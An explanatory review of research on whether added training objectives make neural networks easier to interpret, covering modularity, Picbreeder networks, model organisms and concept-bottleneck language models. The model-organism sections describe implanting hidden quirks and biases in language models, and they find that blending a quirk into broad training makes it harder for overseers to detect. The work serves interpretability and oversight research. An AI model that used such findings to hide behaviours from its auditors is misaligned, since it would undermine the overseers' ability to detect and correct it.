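In 2022, a group of AI safety researchers tried to repeat the retina experiment, partly because they thought modular networks might be easier to interpret. Their networks did not become modular under either fixed or changing goals, whatever mutation rate, population size or method of choosing parents they tried. However, they used simpler rules than the original experiment for choosing which networks reproduced, and they did not attempt the logic-gate version.

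They suggested that repeating the same switch between goals many times could favour networks finely tuned to that switch, which need not be modular. To prevent this, they proposed drawing each new goal from a large set of goals that share the same subproblems, and never using a goal twice. They also acknowledged that their evolutionary procedure might be unable to find the modular solutions.

Another researcher tried a version of this proposal with gradient descent, the standard training procedure for neural networks. The network received pictures of two handwritten digits, x and y, side by side. Under the fixed goal, it had to output their sum, x + y. Under the changing goal, it had to output ax + by, where a and b were random whole numbers that changed after every ten passes through the data. For the last ten passes, this network also had to output x + y.

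The researcher then replaced one of the digits and compared the hidden activity before (v) and after (w):

change = ‖v − w‖ / √(‖v‖ ‖w‖)

In a network with a separate part for each digit, much of the activity should stay the same when one digit changes, so a lower number suggests more modularity. The average was about 0.68 with the fixed goal and 0.55 with changing goals, a fall of about 20%. There were only about four runs of each kind, and in one or two of the runs with changing goals the network learned nothing. The measure would also fall if a network had more activity that never varies, whichever digit changes, and the researcher was not satisfied with the measure.

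### Modules from a cost on connections

Networks can also become modular under a fixed goal. *The evolutionary origins of modularity* (Clune, Mouret and Lipson, 2013) used the same kind of retina and kept the goal of finding objects on both sides. Selection favoured correct answers in every run, and in half of the runs it also favoured networks with short connections, because wiring uses resources in a real brain. Favouring short connections is an added objective, although it concerns the network's structure and not its answers.

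| Result | Correct answers only | With a connection cost |
|---|---|---|
| Modularity score Q | 0.18 | 0.42 |
| Runs with left and right inputs in separate modules | 0% | 56% |
| Runs with a unit that gives the exact answer for each side | 0% | 39% |
| Generations to adapt from "both" to "either" | 65 | 3 |
| Generations to adapt from "either" to "both" | 222.5 | 12 |

The third row is the most relevant to legibility, because a unit whose output exactly indicates whether there is an object on the left is easy to name. The networks with a connection cost were also slightly more accurate. Clune and colleagues found perfect solutions at almost every level of modularity, which explains why selecting for correct answers alone does not lead to modules.

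Part of the rise in Q comes from sparse wiring and has little to do with the task. The connection cost also raised Q, though by less, on a problem that doesn't divide into left and right parts. Even among random networks, those with lower connection costs tended to be more modular.

Changing goals did produce modules in these experiments. At the most favourable rates of change, they raised Q about as much as the connection cost did, and the two together raised it further. The effect was weaker when the goals changed too slowly. The failed replication therefore suggests that the effect depends on details of the setup, but it doesn't show that Kashtan and Alon were wrong.

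The way networks mutate may be one of those details. Friedlander, Mayo and colleagues (2013), in *Mutation Rules and the Evolution of Sparseness and Modularity in Biological Systems*, found that mutating networks by adding random numbers to connection strengths, a common practice, rarely produces modules. Results also differ between simulations of gene networks, in which genes switch one another on and off. In *On the role of sparseness in the evolution of modularity*, selecting for two patterns of gene activity instead of one raised the average normalised modularity score from −0.16 to 2.46. But in *Antagonistic Coevolution Drives Whack-a-Mole Sensitivity in Gene Regulatory Networks*, where the target kept alternating, modularity did not evolve under any combination of settings. That paper notes that an earlier model, which did produce modules, had presented two partly overlapping targets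 at the same time.

### Pictures bred without a fixed target

Experimenters set all these goals, but on Picbreeder, a website where people bred pictures, users chose their own and could change them at any time. A user saw 15 pictures and chose one or more as parents of the next 15. Someone who started with an egg could switch to breeding a teapot if one of the egg's offspring looked like one. Other users could continue from any picture, and over time Picbreeder's users bred thousands of recognisable images, including a skull, a butterfly and an apple.

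A small neural network draws each picture. It takes a pixel's x and y coordinates and its distance from the centre, and outputs the pixel's hue, saturation and brightness. Running the network on every pixel produces the picture. The evolutionary algorithm, NEAT, starts with very simple networks and occasionally adds units and connections.

*Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* (Kumar, Clune and colleagues, 2025) used these networks because people can see everything that happens inside them. The activity of a hidden unit at every pixel also forms a picture, which shows the unit's response to every possible input. Investigators therefore don't have to guess what the unit does from the examples that activate it most, as they do with an image classifier. For example, a unit that computes exp(−x²) outputs about 0.78 at both x = 0.5 and x = −0.5, so the left and right halves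 of its picture mirror each other. Any unit that depends only on this one will be symmetric too.

They first rearranged the skull network into ordinary layers without changing what it computes. Then they gave the same layered architecture new random weights and trained it by gradient descent to output the same colours. The trained network's hidden units look different from the original's, even though the two skulls look the same.

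In the Picbreeder network, left-right symmetry appears in an early layer and persists. Only 24 patterns occur in the whole network, and different units correspond to the skull's outline, the eyes, the nose and the mouth. In the trained network, the hidden units form a patchwork of fine, irregular patterns. Kumar and colleagues could see no left-right symmetry in any of its 12 hidden layers, only in the output.

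The researchers also ran weight sweeps, in which they changed one weight at a time and redrew the picture. In the Picbreeder network, changing one weight opens and closes the skull's mouth, and changing another makes it wink. In the trained network, changing a weight distorts the skull in ways with no obvious meaning. The published sweeps show each network at its best, but the researchers also released all the others. They found the same contrast with two more Picbreeder images.

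### The fractured entangled representation hypothesis

Kumar and colleagues propose that training towards a fixed objective tends to give networks a fractured entangled representation. A representation is fractured if the network handles one concept with several disconnected mechanisms, as the trained network does with the two sides of the skull. It is entangled if things that should be independent affect each other, as when changing someone's hair colour in a picture also changes the trees behind them. They call the opposite a unified factored representation, in which the network uses one mechanism for each concept and separate mechanisms for independent things.

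This claim covers how a network computes its variables as well as how it stores them. A network could pass the linear tests for colour and shape and still use one mechanism to find the colour of round berries and another for long ones. A probe would recover the colour in both cases without showing that there are two mechanisms.

According to the hypothesis, the order of learning is important. Symmetry appeared in the skull's ancestors between about the 20th and 36th evolutionary steps, long before anything looked like a skull, and later pictures inherited it. A network that learns the skull directly has no such stage. In an earlier experiment, researchers gave NEAT a finished Picbreeder image as a fixed target. The resulting networks had many more units and connections than the originals, which suggests that the lack of a fixed target may matter more than the choice between evolution and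 gradient descent.

Picbreeder's history resembles Kashtan and Alon's changing goals, with symmetry as a subproblem that many attractive pictures share. But this doesn't show that changing goals made the networks legible. People chose the parents throughout, and Kumar and colleagues point out that people find regular patterns beautiful. Users may also have preferred pictures whose offspring varied in interesting ways, since those are more fun to breed. If so, they were selecting networks whose weights control things that people can recognise, which is close to selecting for legibility.

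### Doubts about the comparison

The trained network's units might look disordered only because its features lie along directions that don't line up with individual units. Kumar and colleagues tested this by plotting principal components instead of units, and by changing many weights at once in random directions. The trained network still looked disordered, while the Picbreeder skull still changed in meaningful ways.

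The wiring explains part of the difference. In *Compositionality Emerges in a Narrow Depth-Connectivity Regime*, Do, Shah and colleagues (2026) kept the sparse wiring of a Picbreeder network and retrained its weights by gradient descent. Many of the hidden pictures became symmetric, although the result was fragile and fell short of the original network. They also started from a fully connected network and repeatedly removed units whose pictures closely matched another unit's, which cut the number of weights from 5,477 to 343. The remaining units were more regular, an effect that three standard methods of removing weights did not produce. The number of layers that worked best differed from picture to picture.

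Do and colleagues scored each network by the share of its weights that could change slightly without stopping a vision-language model from recognising the picture. A weight that does almost nothing would also pass this test, so the score is only a rough guide to whether the weights control anything meaningful. Still, the experiments show that evolving networks toward a single fixed target does not always lead to complete disorder.

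A larger doubt is whether results from networks that draw one picture apply at all to models trained on broad data. A network that learns to draw a skull is trained on every pixel it will ever have to colour, so it has no new cases where representing the skull's symmetry would help. The diversity hypothesis from the CoinRun study would predict unreadable features under these conditions. The skull is good evidence that a network can perform perfectly without being legible, but it is a poor test of whether more objectives would improve legibility.

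Kumar and colleagues ask what would happen if one network had to draw two skulls, or four, or trillions. They suggest that at some point the network might learn symmetry and reorganise around it. It might also just accumulate more fragments. They left the experiment for future work. It would directly test the effect of adding objectives, in networks where people can see every unit.

Kumar and colleagues' evidence from larger models is mostly about behaviour. GPT-3, a language model from 2020, correctly added up pencils, pens and erasers in all three trials, but failed each time with the same numbers of chickens, ducks and geese. GPT-4 did not make this mistake. They think GPT-4 may have unified its methods of counting, or may have learned enough separate methods to cover the gaps. GPT-3's failure is also ambiguous, because a model could have a single mechanism for addition and sometimes fail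 to use it.

Studies of models' internals are more informative. One transformer trained on moves in the board game Othello tracked the whole board using a large collection of local rules. One rule applied only when a player had just moved to A4 and B4 and C4 were already occupied. A person can read such a rule easily, but an overseer would have difficulty because there are so many rules and understanding one helps little with understanding the next.

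*Are UFOs Real?* (Sheppard, Albalak and colleagues, 2026) suggests that large models may have unified representations of subjects that are common in the training data and fractured representations of rare ones. As evidence of unified representations, it cites regular structures in language models' activity for counting, colours and the days of the week. As evidence of fractured ones, it cites a study in which GPT-5 followed instructions 18.3% less well after changes to the prompt that did not affect its meaning. If this is right, broader training could unify a model's representations of subjects it covers thoroughly, but add fractured representations of subjects it covers only briefly.

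### Whether the difference matters after training

Two networks that draw the same skull can behave differently once training resumes. Lehman and Stanley (2026), in *Unified Factored Representations Resist Catastrophic Forgetting*, studied this with pictures and with the function |x|, which a network of ReLU units can compute as

k × (ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x))

with k = 1. One weight, k, sets the slope on both sides. They retrained networks to produce a different slope using only positive values of x, then retrained them to produce the original slope, and repeated the cycle many times. Afterwards they tested the negative values, which the networks had not seen since the original training.

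Networks built by hand in this unified way kept the negative side much better than networks trained from scratch. Picbreeder networks retrained on only part of a picture had the same advantage. The advantage disappears if the new pattern breaks the symmetry, or if the change is so large that gradient descent disrupts the shared mechanism.

Lehman and Stanley also note that a network can often unify the same data in several equally good ways. Between −1 and 1, |x| is identical to part of a triangular wave, and a network built around the wave would have a weight for frequency instead of slope. A unified network may therefore be easy to read but not legible in the strictest sense, which requires that only one explanation fits.

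### Rewarding activity that another network can compress

Breeding networks by hand is impractical for training large models. In November 2026, Sheppard and colleagues reported an auxiliary loss that pushes gradient descent towards more regular representations. Unlike losses built on human concepts, it doesn't require anyone to specify what the network should represent.

They train a second network, which they call a unified factored organizer, alongside the main one. It is an autoencoder that has to squeeze the main network's activity through a very narrow layer and then rebuild it. The main network minimises

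L = L_task + λ L_aux

where

L_aux = (1/Kn) Σ ‖r̂ₖ − rₖ‖²

In the version closest to the Picbreeder work, rₖ lists hidden unit k's activity on n inputs, r̂ₖ is the autoencoder's reconstruction of that list, and K is the number of units. Sheppard and colleagues first rescale each list to have a mean of 0 and a variance of 1, so the main network can't lower the loss just by shrinking its activity. With this scaling, L_aux is 0 for a perfect reconstruction and 1 if the autoencoder always outputs zero.

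For a butterfly image of 256 by 256 pixels, each unit's picture contains 65,536 numbers, and the autoencoder rebuilds it from two numbers and a label for the unit's layer and type. It can only do this well if the units' pictures all belong to a small family of patterns. Another version compresses a whole layer's activity on one input at a time to four numbers.

In each training step, the main network adjusts its weights while the autoencoder stays fixed, and then the autoencoder adjusts to the main network. If the autoencoder learned from all the activity, it would gradually adapt to the irregular parts and stop discouraging them. It therefore learns only from the parts it already reconstructs best, such as the best quarter for each unit of the butterfly network. The weight λ starts at zero and rises gradually, which gives the main network time to begin learning its task.

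With this loss, gradient descent produced butterfly networks whose hidden units were visibly more symmetric than those of an ordinary trained network. Compressing single units led to many near-copies of regular patterns, and compressing layers led to many units that emphasised the butterfly's overall shape. Some random starting points gave worse results than others. Both networks in the main comparison drew the butterfly's small body slightly less accurately, apparently in exchange for activity that was easier to compress.

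The researchers judged the improvement by eye. Regular pictures are easier to look at, but they don't necessarily correspond to separate things. Kumar and colleagues had warned that the shortest description of a skull picture might leave out a separate control for winking, because the skull never winks. A loss that rewards compression could therefore unify a network's representation without factoring it.

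### Learning to divide sooner

Sheppard and colleagues also tested the loss on a task with a measurable result, division modulo 97. The answer to x/y is the number z for which z × y leaves the same remainder as x when divided by 97. For example, 3/5 is 20, because 20 × 5 = 100, which leaves a remainder of 3. They trained a small transformer on half of the 9,312 possible problems.

Transformers usually memorise the training half of such a task quickly and solve the other half only much later, a delayed jump known as grokking. Weight decay, which pulls the weights towards zero, makes the jump come sooner. The table shows the median number of training steps before a transformer solved at least 99% of the unseen problems, across eight runs of each kind. The autoencoder compressed either hidden-unit activity or attention weights, which set how much the transformer uses each position in the problem.

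| What the autoencoder compressed | With weight decay | Without weight decay |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing (no autoencoder) | 98,000 | 1,255,000 |
| Each attention weight across problems | 8,000 | 11,000 |
| Each hidden unit across problems | 48,000 | Only one run succeeded |
| A layer's attention weights on each problem | 13,000 | 16,000 |
| A layer's hidden units on each problem | 31,000 | 66,000 |

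The best version was about 12 times faster than weight decay alone. Without weight decay, it was about 114 times faster than ordinary training, though two of its eight runs did not succeed within four million steps. These figures count only the transformer's training steps, not the extra computation for the autoencoder. Sheppard and colleagues found the settings for each version by trial and error.

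The best version took 8,000 steps when the autoencoder learned only from the best-reconstructed activity, and 38,000 when it learned from all activity. An autoencoder with fixed random weights also helped when it compressed whole layers, cutting the time to 33,000 steps for attention and 41,000 for hidden units. Some of the benefit therefore comes from forcing activity through a narrow layer, even if the autoencoder hasn't learned what regular activity looks like.

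Faster learning doesn't show that a network is easier for people to understand. Sheppard and colleagues found that an ordinary transformer's activity becomes more regular as it approaches grokking. Plots of a unit's response to every pair of x and y changed from a blur into a clear repeating pattern. They suggest that the same pressure might make a model both more capable and easier to interpret, but they did not test whether people understood the transformers trained with an autoencoder any better.

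The fastest version would also be hard to use on a language model. It needs a fixed place in the autoencoder's input for every possible problem, which is feasible for 9,312 divisions but not for all the sentences a model might receive. The versions that compress one layer at a time avoid this limit, but they still assume that each input position always plays the same role, as it does in a division problem.

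## Language models given extra objectives that do not aim at legibility

Most of the objectives that developers add to a language model are meant to change its behavior, without regard for how legible its internal representations are. To measure how these objectives affect legibility, researchers need something definite to look for in the model. One solution is to train a model to have a known quirk. Such a model is called a model organism. Because researchers know the quirk, they can score an interpretability method on whether it finds the quirk. They can also train the same quirk into a model in several ways and compare how easy it is to find.

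### The traces of narrow training

Most model organisms come from fine-tuning, which means training a finished model further, on examples that are all about the quirk. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, showed that this leaves a trace even when the model reads unrelated text. They ran the original and the fine-tuned model on 10,000 random texts, recorded the middle layer's activity h on the first five tokens, and averaged the difference at each position:

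δ = h(fine-tuned) − h(original)

They then used one tool to translate δ into the words it most resembled. They also added a multiple of δ to the model's activity as it wrote, which made its text more like the fine-tuning material. This technique is called steering. Training on only number sequences had given one model a preference for cats. When they steered that model and asked for a joke about a barista and a quantum physicist, it wrote about "cat coffee".

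The researchers tested 33 model organisms with 1 to 32 billion parameters. They gave the test results to an agent based on GPT-5 and asked it to work out what each model had been fine-tuned for. Compared with agents that could only chat with the models, this agent did more than twice as well at identifying the general purpose and over 30 times better at identifying specific details.

Minder and colleagues suspect that the trace is a form of overfitting. If every example is about cakes, a model can lower its loss by shifting its activity towards cakes on every input. When they removed the shift, the models did worse on the fine-tuning data and better on unrelated text, as expected if the shift is overfitting. Mixing ordinary pretraining text into the fine-tuning data removed most of the trace, but in some cases the model also learned the quirk less well, so a fair comparison has to hold the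 strength of the quirk constant.

### One quirk, seven kinds of training

In *The Model Organism Lottery*, Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026) built 61 model organisms from two small language models, OLMo 2 and Gemma 3, each with about a billion parameters. Each model organism had one of three harmless quirks: believing eight false facts about baking cakes, favouring Italian food, or bringing up submarines whenever the subject was military.

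The researchers used six methods to train each quirk into a finished model. The training data were transcripts of a chatbot showing the quirk, documents that took it for granted, or pairs of answers in which the preferred one showed it, and each kind was used either alone or in an equal mixture with unrelated data. A seventh method added the quirk during ordinary post-training, the stages that turn a text predictor into an assistant. Because OLMo's training data are public, the researchers could return to an earlier version of the model, alter or add less than 2.5% of about 378,000 preference pairs, and rerun the whole preference-training stage.

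They adjusted the training so that the methods produced equally strong quirks. The OLMo model with the submarine quirk built into its post-training mentioned submarines in 80.5% of its answers to military questions. Nearly all the models given a quirk by other methods came within six percentage points of the model with the same quirk built in.

Four methods then tried to find the quirk from the difference in activity between each model and its ancestor.

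| Method | How it uses the difference | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Activation oracle | A language model trained to describe activity puts it into words | Share of correct guesses |
| Steering | Adds it to the model's activity during writing | Rating of the guess from 1 to 5 |
| Logit lens | Treats it as final-layer activity and converts it into predicted words | Total probability of words related to the quirk |
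| Jacobian lens | Does the same after correcting for the effect of later layers | Same as the logit lens |

For the first two methods, another language model guessed the quirk without being told what it was. For the two lenses, a judge model was told the quirk and picked out the relevant words. No people took part in the scoring, although the words and descriptions are human-readable.

The results depended heavily on the training method. The next table gives the best logit-lens score from three layers of the OLMo models.

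| Training | Submarines | Italian food |
|---|---|---|
| Transcripts alone | 0.687 | 0.001 |
| Preference pairs alone | 0.208 | 0.009 |
| Transcripts, mixed with other data | 0.162 | 0.001 |
| Preference pairs, mixed with other data | 0.095 | 0.019 |
| Built into post-training | 0.034 | 0.024 |

For submarines, the highest score is about 20 times the lowest. An earlier version of the study found gaps of 1.2 to 20.4 times across quirks and methods, counting only models that scored above the noise. The ranking for Italian food is almost the reverse of the submarine ranking. Rankings also changed with the readout method, and sometimes with the underlying model. Retraining the cake models with the data in a different order made little difference, so chance in training probably doesn't explain the gaps.

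### Whether blending a quirk in hides it

The built-in models are the most realistic, because an unwanted behaviour in a commercial model would probably arise during broad training. The built-in models scored lowest or second-lowest with activation oracles and steering for almost every quirk, on both underlying models.

Szablewski and colleagues report one exception, the logit lens on Italian food, where the built-in model scored highest. That score came from the middle layer, where they found that readings for this quirk did not rise above the noise, so the exception may mean little. But the logit lens results are inconsistent for the other quirks too. The built-in model scored lowest of five for submarines and third highest of seven for cakes.

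This is moderate evidence that building a quirk into broad training makes it harder to find, since it comes from small models, three harmless quirks and one stage of training. Building a quirk in also changed several other things. The model with the submarine quirk built in was trained on about 385,000 examples at a low learning rate, while the model trained only on submarine preference pairs was trained on 368 examples at a rate four times as high. The quirk could be harder to find because the model learned it slowly, rather than because it learned other things at the same time.

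The evidence is weaker that mixing in other data is enough by itself. In an earlier version of the study, mixing lowered the score with activation oracles in four cases and raised it in two. About 36% of one of the main collections used for mixing turned out to be duplicates, so the mixtures were less varied than the researchers intended.

Narrow training doesn't always leave an obvious trace either. The researchers trained another 96 models on answers written by a model that had the quirk or was told to show it. When the model writing the answers had learned the quirk through training, the quirk was generally much harder to find in the model trained on them, even if those answers were all about the relevant subject.

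Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026), in *How to Train Your Model Organism*, applied Minder and colleagues' test to 19 of the OLMo models. They counted how many of the words recovered from δ were related to the quirk. These are the four cases in which training on the quirk alone left a clear trace.

| Quirk and training | Quirk alone | Mixed with other data |
|---|---|---|
| Cakes, documents | 22.5% | 25.2% |
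| Italian food, preference pairs | 5.5% | 0.0% |
| Italian food, documents | 4.6% | 0.3% |
| Submarines, transcripts | 3.1% | 0.2% |

Mixing almost eliminated the trace in three cases but had no effect in the fourth, where the trace was largest. In the models with built-in quirks, the share was never above 0.5%. These results and those of Minder and colleagues suggest that mixing often removes the constant shift towards one subject, although other methods may still find the quirk.

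In a separate set of models, Wang and colleagues found that mixing in chat data changed how the models wrote out their reasoning on maths problems. With one chat dataset, 11.1% of the reasoning contained bulleted lists, compared with 2.4% without it. The researchers therefore advise against mixing in chat data unless there is another reason to.

### Training for more than the quirk

Wang and colleagues argue that a model organism should show its quirk reliably and only in the right circumstances, remain about as capable as the original model, and have reasoning and internal activity that look natural on ordinary prompts. They measured capability with a test of general knowledge and ratings of the model's conversation. They measured how natural the reasoning was by having another language model try to tell it from the original's.

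To balance these aims, they first trained the quirk in and then averaged the model's weights with those of the original:

W = (1 − q) W(original) + q W(quirky)

With q = 0.8, the model keeps 80% of the change that training made to each weight, so a weight that went from 0.50 to 0.70 becomes 0.66. The experiments used versions of Llama 3.1, an open model with 8 billion parameters, that had learned to make biased medical decisions. In one version that had learned to recommend aggressive treatment whenever the patient was young, reducing q to 0.8 left the bias about as strong, while medical accuracy and the naturalness of the reasoning moved closer to the original model's. When q was 0.6 or lower, the bias became too weak.

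The averaging does not add a loss, although Wang and colleagues call the method multi-objective. They also tried an auxiliary loss that penalised departures from the original model's predictions. This loss made training instil two of the three biases more often, but did not measurably help preserve the model's abilities. They did not test these models for legibility.

Those tests gave mixed results on whether more capable models are easier to read. Among the 19 OLMo models, quirks were easier to find with the logit lens in models with better general knowledge (rank correlation 0.76) when the lens was applied to the quirky model's activity alone, without subtracting its ancestor's. Most of this correlation came from the type of training, because models trained on preference pairs were both more capable and easier to read than those trained to imitate text. Activation oracles showed no link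 between capability and how easy the quirks were to find.

Another set of 80 models had learned hidden rules for deciding whether to buy a car. An agent that tried to work out each rule did better on the more capable models. But so did an agent that saw only ten of a model's answers. Those answers were all correct under the rule, so the model's general ability could not have helped this agent. Simple rules were easier to discover, and learning them reduced a model's general ability less. The link between capability and discovery disappeared once the researchers controlled for the complexity of the rules.

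They also retrained models on the same 80 rules using preference pairs, so each comparison keeps the rule constant. Models whose capability improved most also tended to show the largest gains in what the agent could learn with the logit lens. This is better evidence for a link, though only one other tool out of nine showed a significant relationship, and that result was less robust.

Capability does not reliably predict how easily a quirk can be found. In the medical models, the Jacobian lens revealed more of a bias about race in models with higher medical accuracy (a correlation of 0.49), but less of the biases about gender and age in models that were better at conversation (−0.40 and −0.49).

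### A readable change and a readable model

These studies mostly test whether someone can spot a single added behaviour, not whether the whole model is easy to read. Subtracting the original model's activity from the trained model's removes most of what the two share, including the parts of the original that nobody understands. Much of what remains after narrow training concerns the added behaviour, but broad training also makes many other changes, so the added behaviour is a smaller part of the difference.

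The logit lens's best score for the OLMo model trained only on submarine transcripts was 0.687 with subtraction and about 0.0002 without it. The model's activity was almost as hard to read as before, even though the change in it was obvious. Sparse autoencoders did badly even with subtraction. On prompts unrelated to the quirk, only one of the 12 Gemma models tested scored above the noise, and only slightly.

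Evidence that broad training hides a quirk doesn't contradict the CoinRun study, in which people could interpret more of an agent's features after more varied training. That study looked at how an agent represented its whole game and didn't compare the agent to an earlier version. A broadly trained language model might have more understandable features overall, even if one unwanted behaviour is harder to find in it. None of the model-organism studies tested whether broad training makes features more understandable overall.

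A developer overseeing a model can compare it with earlier versions, but this may not isolate the most important behaviours if they developed gradually alongside thousands of others. Szablewski and colleagues expect quirks that arise earlier in training to be even harder to detect, though they have not tested this. They recommend trying every interpretability method on models trained in several ways, since success on one narrowly trained model is weak evidence that a method will work on the others.

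### Predicting several words ahead

An auxiliary loss added during pretraining comes closer to testing the whole model, because it applies to all of the training text. The usual loss trains a language model only to predict the next token. Multi-token prediction adds losses for the tokens after that, which should lead the model to represent more of what comes later in the text.

Language models encode some information about later tokens without an added loss. *Future Lens* (2023) found that a single hidden state in GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters, contained information about tokens more than one step ahead. This leaves open how much an explicit objective for predicting those tokens adds.

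Czinczoll, de Melo and colleagues (2026), in *LightMTP*, compared several such objectives in models with 1.4 to 1.5 billion parameters. Some versions predicted the later tokens themselves. Their own version predicted the model's hidden activity k tokens later, with the loss

L = 1 − cos(v̂, v)

where v̂ is the prediction, v is the later activity, and cos is their cosine similarity. The loss is 0 when the two point in the same direction. A small extra network makes the prediction, and developers can discard it after training.

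To see what the models' activity contained, the researchers froze each model and fitted linear probes to its last hidden layer. Each probe had to identify the token a certain number of steps ahead. Models trained with an added objective generally gave better readings of later tokens but worse readings of the next one. The researchers measured this trade-off as

cost = (increase in next-token error) / (gain in accuracy on later tokens)

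Their method had the lowest costs. Two of the other methods had costs about a hundred times higher than those of the best version. A further loss term discouraged the model from representing different positions in a text alike. This improved the readings of later tokens but made next-token prediction worse.

*Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models* (2025) ran a similar test on models trained on simple children's stories, using probes to predict tokens up to 20 steps ahead. Such probes measure legibility only in the first sense, linear readability. They could help an overseer see where an answer is heading before the model writes it.

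However, the probes look for much the same information that the added losses train the model to hold. More accurate probe predictions of later tokens don't show that anything else in the model, such as what leads it to predict those tokens, has become easier to read. None of these studies of multi-token prediction had people interpret the models' features, so they don't show whether the added objective makes a language model more legible to humans.

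## A language model trained to be legible

A few developers have trained language models with legibility as an explicit goal, which multi-token prediction doesn't have. Guide Labs, an AI company, gave a language model a list of about 33,000 named concepts and trained it to use them, whereas the compressibility loss for small networks doesn't specify what their activity should represent. The company released this model, Steerling-8B, in February 2026. It has 8 billion parameters and is a large-scale version of the concept bottleneck.

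### Concept bottlenecks and leakage

A concept bottleneck model works in two steps. It first turns an input x into a list of concept activations c, and then computes its answer y from those activations:

x → c → y

Training combines a loss for each step:

L = L_answer + λ L_concept

L_concept compares the activations with labels for which concepts are present, and L_answer compares the model's answer with the correct one. If the second step is a weighted sum, a person can see how much each concept added to the answer.

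The known weakness of this design is leakage, in which an activation carries information beyond the concept it is named for. Suppose a berry network has a unit for "red" that outputs 0.99 for ripe red berries and 0.97 for unripe red ones. The concept loss, −ln(activation), is 0.01 for the ripe berries and 0.03 for the unripe ones, so the difference adds little penalty. But if the next layer gives this unit a weight of 200, the gap of 0.02 changes the answer's score by 4. The unit then encodes ripeness as well as colour, which a person could not tell from its name alone.

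*Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (Madsen, Ismail and colleagues, 2026), the technical account of Steerling-8B, gives the example of a "sports" concept that also carries information about gender. Changing the concept's activation would have exactly the predicted effect on the output, but the name "sports" would only partly describe what had changed.

One remedy, called teacher forcing, is to train the second step on the correct labels instead of the network's own activations. The labels contain no hidden information, so the second step can't learn to rely on any. However, no list of concepts covers everything a model needs to write text, so later bottleneck models for generating data added a second channel of unlabeled concepts. This channel keeps information that the list leaves out, but nobody has named what it holds.

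### Labelling a trillion tokens

The concept loss needs labels for all the training text, so Guide Labs built a system to produce them. A language model first tagged 44 million short passages with free-form phrases, which gave about 14 million different tags. A clustering program sorted the tags into 80,000 groups. The team removed incoherent groups, used a language model to name the rest, and merged near-duplicates, which left 33,732 labels. A smaller model then learned to assign these labels and applied them to about 11 billion passages, or more than a trillion tokens.

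Almost all the labels describe a passage's subject. About 80 describe its tone, 38 describe references to demographic groups, and only eight are relevant to alignment. The list would be of little use to an overseer who wants to know whether a model is being deceptive, however well the model learned the labels.

A language model had named the concepts, so Madsen and colleagues tested whether the names made sense to people. For each of 100 concepts, they listed the words that were unusually common in passages with that label. Nine people saw only these words, proposed a name and rated how clearly the words formed a single concept. The nine judged 55% of the lists recognisable, 27% borderline and 17% incoherent.

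Eight people then rated how well different names fitted the word lists for 34 of the concepts, without knowing where the names came from.

| Source of the name | Average rating (1 to 5) |
|---|---|
| The concept library | 3.98 |
| Another participant | 3.50 |
| A different concept with a similar name | 2.72 |
| A nearby concept in a library classification | 2.08 |

This is good evidence that the naming procedure works when the words form a clear group. But the words came from the labelled training text, so the study tested the library rather than the model. It did not test whether people could understand Steerling-8B's activity or predict its behaviour from the concepts.

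### How an output score splits into concepts

Steerling-8B is a diffusion language model, which learns to fill in masked tokens and writes text in blocks of 64 tokens. For each position, its transformer produces a hidden state h, a list of 4,096 numbers. An ordinary model would multiply h by a list of weights W_y to get the score for each possible token y. Steerling-8B first splits h into three parts:

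h = k̂ + û + ε

The known part is k̂ = Σ kᵢKᵢ, where kᵢ is the activation of named concept i, between 0 and 1, and Kᵢ is a direction that the model learns for it. The unknown part, û, is a similar sum over 101,196 concepts without labels. The residual, ε, is whatever remains. The score of token y therefore splits in the same way:

score = k̂ · W_y + û · W_y + ε · W_y

Named concept i contributes kᵢ(Kᵢ · W_y). Here is an invented example for the word "verdict".

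| Part | Activation | Effect at full activation | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Criminal trials" | 0.9 | 4.0 | 3.6 |
| "News reporting" | 0.5 | 1.0 | 0.5 |
| All unknown concepts | | | 2.4 |
| Residual | | | 1.0 |
| Total score | | | 7.5 |

Removing "criminal trials" from the sum would lower the score to exactly 3.9. An ordinary linear probe offers no such guarantee.

The split is exact because the residual is defined as whatever the other two parts leave out of h. The three parts always add up to h, so the scores are the same as if h had gone straight to the output. Random directions plus a residual would also give an exact split. The split is informative only if training makes the named concepts account for much of the scores.

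An earlier description of the design, *Scaling Interpretable Language Models to 8 Billion Parameters* (Ismail, Nguyen and Adebayo, 2025), left out the residual, so every prediction had to pass through the concepts. The team kept the residual after later tests on a smaller model, in which accuracy on HellaSwag, a test of choosing sensible endings, was about 31% without it and 36% with it.

### The four losses

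Steerling-8B's main training objective is

L = L_LM + λ₁L_concept + λ₂L_rec + λ₃L_indep

with all three coefficients set to 1. L_LM is the usual language-modelling loss, the average of −log p(correct token) over the masked positions.

The concept loss has to allow for labels that apply to a whole passage without showing which words express the concept. If k_c,t is the activation of concept c at masked position t, the probability that the concept appears somewhere in the passage is

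P_c = 1 − Π(1 − k_c,t)

With activations of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.5, this is 1 − 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.64. The loss compares P_c with the label y_c, which is 1 if the passage has the concept and 0 otherwise, and averages over all n concepts:

L_concept = −(1/n) Σ [y_c log P_c + (1 − y_c) log(1 − P_c)]

The reconstruction loss trains the unknown part to hold everything that the correct labels leave out. If k̂* is the known part calculated from those labels, the loss is the average over masked positions of

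L_rec = ‖û − (h − k̂*)‖²

The independence loss discourages the unknown part from repeating what the known part already represents. Let Φ and Ψ be tables of k̂ and û at M masked positions, with the average of each column subtracted, and let d be the length of h. Then

L_indep = ‖ΨᵀΦ‖² / (d²(M − 1))

This is zero when the two parts have no linear correlation. In pretraining, the reconstruction and independence losses adjust only the unknown channel, so the concept loss is the only one of the three added losses that shapes the rest of the transformer.

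To limit leakage, the team used teacher forcing at every step at first, then gradually reduced it to half of the steps. In a smaller model, reducing it to zero during pretraining left performance unchanged, but the concepts' directions matched their names less well, with the match levelling off at about 2.6 instead of reaching 3.7 on a scale from 1 to 5. Without the correct labels, the concepts apparently shifted towards whatever helped the model predict text.

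### What the concepts cost

To measure how much the concept channels reduce performance, Madsen and colleagues trained four families of models: next-token predictors and diffusion models, each with and without the channels. They say the study covers three orders of magnitude of compute and conclude that the concepts reduce performance by a small, fixed amount. Ismail and colleagues had reported a similar result for three sizes of model, where average accuracy on five benchmarks was almost the same with and without concepts.

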